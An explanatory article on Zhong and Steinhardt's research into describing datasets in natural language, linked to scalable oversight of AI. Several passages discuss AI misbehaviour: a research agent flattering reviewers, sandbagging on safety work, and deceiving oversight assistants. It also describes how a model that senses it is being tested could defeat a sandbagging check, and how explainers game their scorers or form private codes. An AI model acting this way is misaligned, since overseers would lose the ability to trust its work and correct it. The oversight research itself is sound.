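# Jacob Steinhardt and Ruiqi Zhong on explaining datasets in natural language

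## The problem, and why its authors connect it with overseeing AI

Describing a dataset in natural language means stating, in short, readable phrases, what its contents have in common or how they differ from those of another dataset. For example, airline reviews by economy passengers might mention lack of legroom more often than reviews by first-class passengers do. Analysts have traditionally found such patterns by reading. Between 2022 and 2024, Ruiqi Zhong, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, his adviser Jacob Steinhardt, and colleagues published three papers on doing much of this work with language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

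Zhong had worked since 2018 on bias, interpretability and translating sentences into programs, and turned in 2021 to the question of how people can supervise AI systems. Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which raised the same question, and later co-founded Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI models. Their interest in supervision is why their papers about text analysis also make a claim about AI safety.

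### Why reading and counting fall short

Suppose a developer has the logs of a million chatbot conversations and wants to know what users ask for. The logs are a corpus, a collection of text samples, and each conversation is one sample. Reading them all at thirty seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. In practice, the developer reads a few hundred and relies on the impression they give.

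Nobody has a good rule for how many outputs are enough. In the user study behind *Beyond One Output* (2026), participants talked about the "diversity" or "similarity" of a model's outputs but had no shared way to measure either, and they needed anywhere from a handful of outputs to hundreds before they could judge. One participant wondered whether stories with quite different plots still count as similar if they all feature a boy called Joe and a dog called Fido.

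Comparing two corpora is even harder, because the reader has to keep both in mind. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of doctors who compare reports from patients who took drug A with reports from patients who took drug B. The doctors might suspect that patients on drug A mention feelings of paranoia more often, then reread both sets of reports to check. In the comparisons the researchers collected, each corpus had about 17,000 samples on average.

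Older statistical methods can process a whole corpus, but their output can be hard to interpret. Word counts show which words are frequent, or more frequent in one corpus than in another. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and gives each word a weight in each group. A developer who sees "story", "character" and "chapter" at the top of a list can guess that users want fiction, but many lists are less clear. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites human studies in which the most probable words of a topic did not form a coherent category.

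Embeddings capture more of the meaning but are even less readable. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. An algorithm can then group the developer's conversations into clusters with similar embeddings, but the centre of a cluster is just another long list of numbers. To find out what the cluster is about, the developer has to read some samples and guess. The samples may share a clear theme, such as "asks about COVID symptoms", or they may have no theme that a person could name.

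The three papers use predicates where older methods use numbers. A predicate is a short phrase that is true or false of a single sample. In an example from the 2024 paper, "discusses the U.S. Election" is true of a user's question about whether Georgia is a swing state this year. A search for the word "election" could miss this question, but a person who knows American politics would see the connection at once. In *Augmenting Statistical Models with Natural Language*, a guest post on Steinhardt's blog, Zhong divides the usual analysis into three steps: thinking of features that might matter, marking every item for every feature, and fitting a model to the marks. Traditional statistics covers only the last step and leaves the first two to people.

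These papers use the judgement of crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, as the standard for whether a phrase fits a text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) take a majority vote. They acknowledge that annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about what "offensive" means, so the answer for such predicates depends partly on whom the researchers hired.

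### What Zhong means by oversight

Zhong and colleagues connect this with AI safety in a single paragraph of the 2022 paper. Machine learning systems often fail on kinds of input that were rare in their training, so the people in charge could use a plain description of how new inputs differ from the training data as a warning. More broadly, they hope such descriptions will help people oversee complicated systems.

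Zhong explained the reasoning more fully a year later in *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer*, an essay for fellow researchers in natural language processing (NLP). He defines alignment as controlling AI systems so that they fulfil their designer's intended goal, excluding work that only makes them more capable. He deliberately avoids assuming that AI systems pursue goals of their own. He includes two challenges in alignment. One is specification, which means working out what the system should do when people want different things. The other is oversight, which means enabling people to evaluate a system's output reliably, especially on tasks where the system does better than the individual developers, annotators or users who have to judge it.

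Zhong gives two reasons why this is difficult. First, checking takes time or expertise, since someone judging a summary of a 3,000-word article must first read the article, and someone judging a legal draft must be a lawyer. Second, people are fallible. A confident, professional tone can persuade them that the information is right, and a system trained on their ratings may learn to produce work that only looks good. His lecture *Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System* gives the example of an AI research agent that aims for high marks from reviewers, which could polish its plots, add pointless proofs and praise the reviewers' own papers.

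Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI systems correctly even on work too long or too hard for them to check unaided. In the lecture, Zhong offers a recipe for it called "Propose & Reduce". The AI system proposes candidate answers. The researcher then finds a way to replace the question "is this answer correct?", which the human cannot answer, with an easier question that the human can answer.

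### Choosing database queries without knowing SQL

Zhong's worked example comes from *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), a study he did without Steinhardt. The researchers tested whether people who cannot program could pick out the correct query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Two candidate queries may look almost the same but differ in a way that even an expert would struggle to spot by eye.

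For the question "How old is the youngest person from department A?", Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, generates several candidate queries. The software runs each one on a tiny table listing Alice (26, department A), Bob (23, department A) and Cathy (28, department B). The annotator sees the question, the table and the results, but not the queries, and picks 23 as the correct result. If a query returned 28 because it looked for the oldest person overall, the software then rates it less likely to be correct.

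It loses ground without dropping out, because annotators make mistakes. The software updates its belief in each query *s* by Bayes' rule:

new probability of *s* ∝ old probability of *s* × P(annotator's response | output of *s* on this table)

The researchers at first assumed that an annotator answers correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random. If three equally likely queries give three different results and the annotator must choose one of them, a single response then raises the probability of the matching query from 33% to 80%.

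How much an annotator's answer reveals depends on the table. If it lists only two people, aged 26 and 23 and both in department A, then "youngest person" and "youngest person in department A" both return 23, so the answer cannot distinguish them. If "oldest person in department A" is a third candidate and all three are equally likely, a reliable answer provides 0.92 bits of information. Adding a 19-year-old in department B gives each query a different result and raises this to 1.58 bits. To find informative tables, the software generates large random databases, keeps the most informative one, and deletes records from it while trying to preserve what it reveals. Annotators saw tables with about eight records on average.

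Eleven university students with no computer science degree and no experience of SQL worked through 240 questions from Spider, an existing dataset that database experts had labelled. Each question went to two or three students, who answered about two multiple-choice items apiece. The software pooled their responses and chose a query. The results, by Spider's own levels of difficulty, were these:

| Correct queries | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
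|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Students with the tool | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Original expert labels | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |

The gain over Codex is solid, but the tie with the experts needs more care. Two of the researchers drew up the answer key with their own tool and changed 61 of the 240 expert labels, so the experts' 75% is the share of labels they left unchanged. They did keep the original label whenever a question was ambiguous, and the corresponding author of Spider endorsed the corrections. The experts had also worked without a model to suggest queries. The students could not score above 88%, the share of questions for which Codex's list of candidates contained a correct query.

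Zhong and colleagues' examples of AI outputs that are laborious to verify include summaries of whole books and descriptions of what a large body of text contains. So dataset descriptions, which may help with oversight, also need overseeing themselves. The same method applies to them. A model, the proposer, suggests a phrase, and the checker judges whether it is true of one sample at a time, which most people can do, rather than of the whole corpus. A couple of judgements per student were enough for a database query, but a claim about how often a phrase holds across thousands of samples may take hundreds. In the papers on datasets, a second model, the verifier, therefore makes most of those judgements, so anyone who relies on the description also relies on the verifier.

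### Steinhardt's case for specialised assistants

Steinhardt has since built a wider programme on the gap between finding an answer and checking it. He argues that human supervision alone will not keep up as AI errors become harder to detect. In his view, general-purpose chatbots will not solve this problem either, because they will not be superhuman at supervision until AI is superhuman in general, which is too late. He therefore proposes improving oversight without waiting for progress on everything else, which requires training data.

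Finding the circumstances in which a coding assistant slips malware into a user's program may take an enormous search, but confirming such a case is comparatively easy. Steinhardt thinks the same is true of most facts that people want to know about an AI system. If a finding is easy to check, the check can serve as an automatic reward, and developers can train a specialised assistant on very large numbers of such searches, as they have trained models to do mathematics and write code. He also gives a political reason for this approach. If good oversight did not require the most capable general model, groups outside the leading laboratories could do it, without the conflict of interest those laboratories have in judging their own products.

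Steinhardt sorts the questions an overseer might ask into what happened, what could have happened, and why it happened. Each can concern a model's behaviour, its internal representations or its training data. Searching for prompts that would bring out harmful advice addresses what could have happened, while changing one part of a prompt to see whether the behaviour changes addresses why. Describing a dataset answers questions about what happened, such as which kinds of flattery appear in a set of transcripts or which passages in a training corpus bear on biological weapons.

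The easy check is less complete for such summaries than for the malware. A person can confirm sample by sample that a phrase fits, but this does not show whether the summary left out something more important. Steinhardt proposes comparing summaries in pairs. If one has a serious gap, some other summary would make a human reader notice it and should win the comparison. This works only if a person or model produces the better summary.

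To test the assistants as a whole, he proposes asking people probing questions about the overseen system after they have worked with an assistant, and checking whether their answers are accurate. Users of a better assistant should give more correct answers and be surprised less often. This is a stricter test of dataset descriptions than agreement with crowdworkers, since a phrase can be true of a corpus without giving the reader any useful information about the model that produced it.

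Readers sympathetic to the programme have pressed Steinhardt on cases where checking is difficult. A model might exploit a flaw in its grading too subtly for expert programmers to notice, or sandbag (deliberately underperform) on safety research where nobody knows what full effort would look like. Steinhardt replied that such properties should break down into simpler ones that people can verify. Transluce's later post, *Foundation Models for Oversight*, shows what this could mean in practice. To look for sandbagging, a short program generates twenty tasks of a given kind and gives each to the model twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the skill of the replies from 0 to 10, and a drop of more than 1.5 points under the label counts as sandbagging. Anyone can rerun the program, but it only checks for this drop. A model that guessed it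 was being tested even without the label could underperform both times and show no drop.

The other worry, raised by one reader, is that the overseen model could learn to deceive the assistant as it becomes more capable, especially if developers use the assistant's verdicts in training and so give the model practice against it. Using the assistant only for audits would reduce that risk, but also much of the assistant's value. Steinhardt largely accepted the concern about training against such tools, and said it was not obvious to him that today's reward-based methods are the right way to align models in the long run. He hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch deception. He also suggested that the overseer could be much smaller than the leading models, and so less likely to develop strange properties of its own. That second reassurance has since weakened, because in a September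 2026 talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) reported training oversight assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters.

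## Describing how two collections of text differ: the 2022 system

The first of the three papers uses this scheme of suggesting and checking to find a short description that fits samples from one corpus more often than samples from another. If one corpus holds this year's opinions about the pandemic and the other last year's, a good answer might be "is more optimistic about the pandemic". Zhong and colleagues treat this as an ordinary machine learning problem, except that the computer learns an English phrase instead of a set of numbers.

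### Scoring a description

A description is good if it helps a person tell the two corpora apart. Suppose both contain sentences from reviews of research papers, and the first is described as "more positive". A person sees one random sentence from each corpus, without knowing which is which. One praises a paper's "impactful task" and the other calls its approach "too trivial". If the person finds the sentence from the first corpus more positive, they can use the description to sort the pair correctly.

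Classification accuracy, or CA, is the share of pairs that a description sorts correctly:

CA(*s*) = average of *h*(*x*₁, *x*₀) over random pairs

Here *s* is the description, *x*₁ comes from the first corpus, and *x*₀ comes from the second. *h* is 1 if most crowdworkers consider *x*₁ "more *s*" than *x*₀, and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect description would score 1.

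In their conference slides, Zhong and colleagues put the cost of having people judge 100 pairs at about $10 per description. That is too much for a search through many candidates, so a verifier takes the crowdworkers' place. It answers questions such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" A verifier that leaned towards "yes" would inflate the score, so the software asks again with the two sentences swapped and subtracts the second answer:

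estimated *h*(*x*₁, *x*₀) = ½ × [V(*s*, *x*₁, *x*₀) − V(*s*, *x*₀, *x*₁) + 1]

V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the verifier outputs "yes" on 70% of pairs in the right order and on 20% after the swap, the estimated accuracy is (0.7 − 0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A verifier that always output "yes" would score (1 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.5, no better than the coin toss.

### Sixty candidates from a few samples

The proposer is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Zhong and colleagues show it five samples from each corpus. Where the corpora overlap, five random samples may not reveal the difference, so they train a classifier to predict which corpus each sample came from and use its confidence to find samples that do. They draw ten random sets from the 5% of samples it classifies most confidently, ten from the top 20%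 and ten from all samples. GPT-3 generates two descriptions for each set, which makes 60 candidates.

Without restrictions, GPT-3 might generate the description "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical" for one group. This makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group, but the verifier processes only individual samples. The software therefore blocks words such as "group" and cuts the description off at the first comma or full stop.

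The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It scores each candidate on 400 random pairs, and the user sees the five best. *Explaining Data Patterns in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rival method, iPrompt, which ranks candidates by how well they work as prompts.

Neither model had been built for this task and no training data existed, so the researchers wrote ten descriptions by hand and had GPT-3 suggest more, keeping new ones until they had 302. These ranged from trivial features, such as ending with the word "yay", to political positions, such as "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote 15 samples to match each description. The researchers banned obvious words to stop it from repeating the description, so a sample for "loves school" might praise a helpful adviser.

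For each description, the researchers usually took the non-matching samples from those that matched other descriptions. This would not work for "uses past tense", which is true of many random sentences, so they wrote contrasting descriptions such as "uses future tense". Three crowdworkers checked each matching sample. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to produce a description from five matching and five non-matching samples, and UnifiedQA to tell which of two samples fitted a description better.

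### The test on 54 tasks

For the main test, the researchers used 54 existing tasks of sorting texts into two classes, such as messages that are or are not about sports. Each task came with one or more human descriptions of the positive class. The system had to describe how the positive samples differed from the negative ones.

An automatic measure of similarity to the human descriptions barely separated the systems, with 0.930 for the best and 0.899 for the worst. The authors therefore rated all 1,350 descriptions themselves, without knowing which system had written which. For each task they counted the best of a system's five descriptions:

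| System | Same meaning as a human description | Close to one | Total out of 54 | Total if only the first description counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, fine-tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 41 (76%) | 32 (59%) |
| GPT-3 Curie, fine-tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 33 (61%) | 24 (44%) |
| GPT-3 Curie, not fine-tuned, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 17 (31%) | 11 (20%) |
| GPT-3 Curie, not fine-tuned, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 4 (7%) | 3 (6%) |
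| Memorisation control, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 10 (19%) | 7 (13%) |

Curie and Davinci are versions of GPT-3, and Curie is the smaller. Fine-tuning is the extra training on the 302 descriptions. The memorisation control, which could suggest only those 302 descriptions, succeeded on 10 tasks. The fine-tuned systems succeeded on 33 and 41, so repeating the training data cannot explain their results.

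Adding the verifier to plain Curie raised the total from 4 to 17, and fine-tuning then raised it to 33. The researchers lacked the resources to test a fine-tuned proposer without a verifier, so it is unclear how much the verifier still contributes after fine-tuning. They noticed that the fine-tuned proposer sometimes wrote unrelated descriptions or focused on the details of one sample, and that the verifier helped remove such descriptions.

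On six tasks, Davinci's suggestions did not match the human description at all. For questions that ask about an entity, its best suggestion was that they contain a word rhyming with "tree". But two of the other mismatches come from a dataset where the system was right and the human descriptions were misleading.

### Flaws in well-known datasets

That dataset is SUBJ, which researchers use to test whether a model can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the subjective class as quotes from film reviews and the objective class as plot summaries. The authors reread the 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ and confirmed that its subjective sentences came from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and its mostly objective ones from IMDb plot summaries. Several recent papers had overlooked this, including one of Zhong's. A model could therefore do well on SUBJ by recognising film reviews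 rather than subjectivity in general.

The system also rediscovered a known flaw in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Given only the second sentences, the system found that the contradictory ones more often contained a negative statement. A model can exploit this by looking for "not" or "never" in the second sentence and ignoring the first. Other researchers had reported the problem in 2018, so the result serves as a check on the system.

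In a dataset of text messages, the system found that spam had more hyperlinks than other messages. To test whether a classifier relied on this pattern, the authors took one that was 99% accurate on the dataset and gave it ten of their own research messages, all containing links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after they deleted the links. Ten messages is a small sample, but the complete reversal is strong evidence that the classifier relies on links. The description alone could not have shown this, since a classifier need not use every pattern in its training data.

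The spam finding came mostly from the proposer, which was much larger than the verifier. The verifier was worse at spotting links than a simple rule would be. The authors expected larger verifiers to do better and suggested adding a symbolic component for numerical questions.

They also compared the system with an expert, one of the authors, on ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences. For each cluster, he read 20 samples and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's five. Based on crowdworkers' judgments, the descriptions he picked had an average accuracy of 0.80, and the ones he wrote had 0.77. This suggests that picking from a short list can work about as well as reading samples and writing a description unaided. It does not show that the system is better, because the test covered only ten clusters and the expert chose the system's entries.

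### Words that fit but leave room for doubt

Even an accurate description can be ambiguous if people interpret it differently, as they do with "offensive". Zhong and colleagues argue that future systems need to consider the listener's background.

Several descriptions can also fit the same difference. In SUBJ, "subjective" and "from a film review" apply to mostly the same sentences, so accuracy alone cannot show which describes the dataset better. In another task, the human description was about people needing shelter, while the system's was about earthquakes. The authors leave it to the user to decide whether a correlation is a flaw in the dataset or what the dataset was meant to capture. A single short phrase may also be too simple to describe a difference that has many aspects. The authors suggest combining phrases in future work, but note that people may know more than they can put into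 words.

### From datasets to neurons

The 2022 paper opens with the question of which inputs trigger a given neuron in a deep learning model. A neuron is a small unit that produces a number, its activation, for each token of a text. Texts that trigger the neuron can form one corpus and other texts the second, and the description of how they differ might be "is military-related". The paper offers this only as an illustration, but explaining neurons in natural language became a research programme of its own. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for every neuron in the older GPT-2.

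In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce made the method cheap enough to describe all 458,752 neurons of this type in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about $0.046 per neuron, or $21,000 in total. They collect the text excerpts that activate each neuron most strongly. An explainer model is given 10 to 20 of these, with the most active tokens highlighted, and generates possible descriptions. A second model, the simulator, uses only a description to predict the activation at each token of a new excerpt. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

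One neuron was active on excerpts in English, Russian and Italian with no obvious shared topic. Of five candidate descriptions, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. A list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the highest-scoring descriptions, so that it needed fewer attempts to write a good one. They used this model's descriptions to train an explainer with 8 billion parameters, which scored slightly higher still. This supports Steinhardt's case for specialised assistants, since a small model with the right training data did better than a general-purpose model without it.

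For 100 neurons, descriptions from the tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, who co-wrote the paper, had scored highest of four people in a trial and could see the simulator's scores while revising, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with the machine's 25. In a 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt called the machine's descriptions "at or slightly above human quality". That is true of how well this simulator predicts activations from them, but the result doesn't show that people find them more useful.

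### Can the explainer learn to please its scorer?

A reader asked Steinhardt whether independent people had evaluated the descriptions, because with enough training such methods tend to produce explanations that the scoring language model rates highly but that don't sound good to people. Steinhardt replied that the score depends on real activations, not on a model's rating of the wording. He conceded that an explainer could still score higher by writing in a way that suits the simulator, and thought this was probably happening. He pointed to the comparison with human descriptions and to spot checks in which the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better.

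Choi and colleagues had raised the same concern about their simulator, which they had trained on machine-written descriptions. They repeated the human comparison with a larger model that had no such training. The machine scored 0.38 and the humans 0.34, which reduced the machine's lead from 0.06 to 0.04. The original simulator's training therefore probably does not explain the whole advantage. The larger model was still a language model, however, and Choi and colleagues proposed collecting predictions from people as a better standard.

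Research on a related method shows that training the writer and the scorer together can produce inaccurate explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn a set of activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. This goal doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers start from human-readable summaries to keep the text readable, but the explanations still contain false details, often on the right general theme.

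*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests what happens when the starting summaries are deliberately false. The resulting model reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal model, explaining 68% of their variance against 70%, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal model made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time. Both models usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction.

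In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depends on. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. A separately trained reconstructor largely ignored the codes but still responded to true claims. The neuron explainer has less chance to develop a code, because it learns from descriptions in ordinary language and its simulator does not keep adapting to it. Checking its descriptions with a second simulator, as Choi and colleagues did, is also a way to look for a code.

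The choice of test excerpts is another weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checking whether the scores fell. Correlation generally passed, but it failed when computed on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. Choi and colleagues use such a mixture, with 20 top excerpts and five random ones. If a neuron responds to pets and none of the random excerpts mentions a wild animal, "animals" can predict its activations as well as "pets" does. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unconnected with the Bible. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes part of the problem to neurons that respond to several distinct concepts. It splits their descriptions into parts because a single description would be vague.

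Steinhardt and others have since tried having a model describe its own internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a model to describe the model's features, which are patterns in its activations. Each feature is inserted into the copy, which describes it without reading any excerpts. On unseen features, a language model judge gave these descriptions 76 out of 100 for similarity to existing labels. Copying the label of the most similar known feature scored 59, and a trained model from a different family scored 70. The new descriptions did slightly better than the existing labels on the simulator's score. The researchers attribute this to errors in the labels, but the new descriptions could also have scored higher because their wording suits the simulator.

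### Comparing the outputs of AI models

Recent work has also returned to the original task, often with AI systems' outputs as the two corpora. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) keeps the proposer but changes how its descriptions are checked. The proposer receives texts from two models and describes how they differ. The verifier receives the description and one new text, but not the text's source, and scores from 0 to 100 how likely the text is to come from a particular model. The final measure is the probability that a random text from that model scores higher than a random text from the other, which is close to classification accuracy.

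Unlike the 2022 system, the method also corrects for testing many descriptions at once. With 400 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most 0.025. The best of 60 worthless descriptions could therefore reach about 0.55 by luck, so a winning score only slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence that the description distinguishes the two collections.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead replace the proposer, using a sparse autoencoder in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. This network breaks a language model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model labels each feature once, after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, which is a small version of the 2022 task. To compare corpora, the software counts how often each feature occurs in each corpus, and a language model summarises the largest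 differences. Another model then checks the descriptions against every response.

The differences found this way were larger on average than those found by having a language model compare samples directly, and finding them cost between an eighth and half as much. In one comparison, xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. When the researchers planted ten unusual texts among 990 others, counting features recovered the planted patterns. A language model that read all 1,000 texts, far more than five samples, was still an unreliable proposer because it found the patterns in some orderings of the texts and missed them in others.

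The feature method can find only differences for which it has a label. The researchers used an autoencoder with 65,536 features but had labels for only 61,521, possibly because its developer had removed many features related to harmful content. Someone using the method to look for harmful behaviour could therefore miss it.

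## Adding the user's goal: the 2023 system and its benchmarks

The 2022 system looks for any difference between two corpora, whether or not it is useful to the user. Suppose a student compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn which writing style earns good marks. The description "achieves higher scores" separates the two sets perfectly but doesn't help the student. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues therefore had the user state a goal along with the two corpora, and judged each description on whether it is true and relevant to the goal.

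### Validity and relevance

Validity is how much more often a predicate is true in one corpus than in the other:

V(*h*) = average of T(*h*, *x*) over corpus A − average of T(*h*, *x*) over corpus B

Here *h* is the predicate, *x* is a sample, and T is how certain people are that *h* is true of *x*. Three crowdworkers rate each sample on a scale from "certainly yes" (1) to "certainly no" (0), and the researchers average their answers. If "mentions lack of legroom" is clearly true of 30 in 100 reviews of one airline and 14 in 100 of another, its validity is 0.16, a modest difference. Given one review of each airline, someone who used the phrase to tell which was which, tossing a coin whenever it fitted both or neither, would be right 58% of the time.

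Raters score relevance from 0 to 2, assuming the description is true. For the student's goal, "write in first person" scores 2 because it concerns style, "use the word 'I'" scores 1 because it hints at a style without quite being one, and "argue for abortion" scores 0. The authors also rated significance, or how much the user gains from learning the fact. For a retailer reading product reviews, "says the wrench is missing" is more significant than a general complaint about quality, because the retailer can act on it.

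### What the goal changes in the system

The proposer's prompt includes the user's goal, where the corpora came from, and who is asking. The proposer still suggests 60 candidates, but it now reads up to 25 samples at a time. The software picks these samples so that no single word is much more common in those from one corpus than in those from the other, which steers the proposer away from differences that a word count would find.

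GPT-3 then rewrites any comparison as a plain predicate, so that "is more likely to include slang" becomes "includes slang". This does not fix every predicate. For example, "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly" will rarely be true of a review of Delta, even if Delta's staff are unfriendly.

The verifier is Flan-T5, an open Google model that the researchers fine-tuned on 3,138 crowdworker ratings. It estimates T for one sample at a time, and the system keeps a candidate only if a significance test gives a p-value of 0.001 or less. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

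The verifier does not use the goal, so relevance depends entirely on the proposer. Jiang and colleagues later used the goal differently in their feature-based method, where the user's query selects which features count. The software can then group texts by tone, for example, and ignore their topic.

Zhong and colleagues also divide each corpus in half. The system proposes and scores candidates on the exploration half, and people check the results on the validation half, which the system never uses. A pattern that turned up only because the system searched hard through the exploration half should not reappear in the validation half.

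### SynD5: finding the less obvious difference

Nobody knows the right answers to most open-ended questions about real corpora, so the researchers built SynD5, a set of 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each problem, two corpora differ in two ways. For example, corpus A might be entirely in English and corpus B entirely in French, while 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts in A are about sport and the same share of those in B are about art. If the user asks about topic, the correct answer is "is sports-related". "Is in English" is also true of corpus A and is easier to notice, but it counts as wrong because it doesn't describe the topic.

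Each corpus contains only ten texts, so SynD5 tests whether a system picks the difference the user asked about, and not whether it can search a large collection. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one:

| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

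With GPT-4, adding the goal raised accuracy from 15% to 27%, and adding the verifier raised it from 8% to 27%. Without the verifier, the system picks a candidate at random, so much of the verifier's benefit comes from having any sensible way to choose.

Under this strict standard, the best version still failed on nearly three-quarters of the problems. When the researchers also accepted related answers, such as "sports recruitment" when the correct answer was "sport", the best score rose to 53%. On that looser standard, the goal helped GPT-4 only when the verifier was also used. Without the verifier, GPT-4 scored 24% whether or not it had the goal.

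A stronger proposer did not clearly improve results either. GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model, also reached 27%. On a version of the test built from *New York Times* articles, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 61% and GPT-4 scored 55%.

### OpenD5: 675 real questions

The researchers spent nine months assembling OpenD5, a benchmark of realistic problems. It has 675 pairs of corpora, with 4.4 million text samples in total. Of these problems, 278 come from the social sciences, 169 from the humanities, 131 from machine learning, 87 from business and 10 from health. One compares lies with honest statements in the board game Diplomacy, and another compares descriptions of start-ups that succeeded and failed. The researchers wrote the goals themselves and acknowledge that they were guessing what experts in each field would want to know.

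To test whether including the user's goal made descriptions more relevant, Zhong, Steinhardt and their coauthors had GPT-3 generate descriptions for 100 problems with and without the goal. Three of them rated all 400 descriptions without knowing which had been generated with the goal. They judged 79% fully relevant with the goal and 52% without it. Including the goal also reduced the share of irrelevant descriptions from 32% to 12% and raised the average rating from 1.20 to 1.68.

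Ratings from crowdworkers and GPT-4 also rose, but by less. The crowdworkers' average rose from 1.44 to 1.56, and their ratings barely correlated with the authors' (0.10). GPT-4's average rose from 1.12 to 1.49, and its ratings correlated more strongly with the authors' (0.45). The authors suspect that crowdworkers are careless. But crowdworkers' judgments are also the standard for validity, although that question is simpler and the workers first had to pass a qualification test.

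### Thirteen discoveries out of 3,296

Across OpenD5, the system produced 3,296 descriptions that passed its own test. Having people check just 21 of them cost about $1,500. The authors picked these 21 by hand, choosing descriptions that were fully relevant, needed no expert knowledge and seemed likely to pass with fewer than 200 samples. Thirteen passed:

| Texts in which the phrase is more often true | Phrase (some shortened) | Validity: people | Validity: verifier |
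|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigrants, compared with Trump's | argues for fair and just treatment of immigrants | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Trump's speeches on immigrants, compared with Obama's | refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Sentences on which one of two language models errs | has an informal tone | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary, compared with Air Canada's | mentions lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 |
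| Women's happy moments, compared with men's | mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Arguments that GPT-3 Curie misjudged and a rival model did not | uses positive or uplifting language | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Song lyrics from the 1980s, compared with the 1970s | references violence or aggression | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Sentences in the dataset SNLI, compared with MNLI | involves physical activity | 0.13 | 0.37 |
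| Tweets by bots, compared with people's | contains business or finance keywords | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| ABC headlines from 2010, compared with 2014 | mentions disasters and crimes | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| ABC headlines from 2020, compared with 2019 | discusses coronavirus | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| A cluster of Wikipedia texts | references pop culture | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| A cluster of poems | uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.09 | 0.45 |

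Several of these are useful. SNLI is built from image captions, which would explain the references to walking and climbing. Curie's errors on uplifting arguments suggest that it confused "undermines the claim" with "sounds negative", which a developer could try to fix.

Because the authors tested 21 phrases at once, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false findings below 10%. The thirteenth-smallest p-value then has to be at most 0.10 × 13/21, or 0.062. That p-value, for the finding about disasters and crimes, is 0.070, so twelve is the safer count of significant findings.

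Nobody knows how many of the other 3,275 descriptions would pass. The success rate among the 21 can't be used to estimate this, since the authors chose them partly because they looked likely to succeed.

The later method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* avoids this problem by testing every description on fresh prompts. When the researchers compared a Llama model with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, 108 of 135 descriptions passed on average. After a narrower edit to a model's knowledge, 41 of 135 passed. However, a language model checked the descriptions, so these rates don't show how often people would agree with them.

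When the researchers planted known personalities in a model, nearly every description passed, but only about 65% named the planted trait. The rest typically described something related but less specific.

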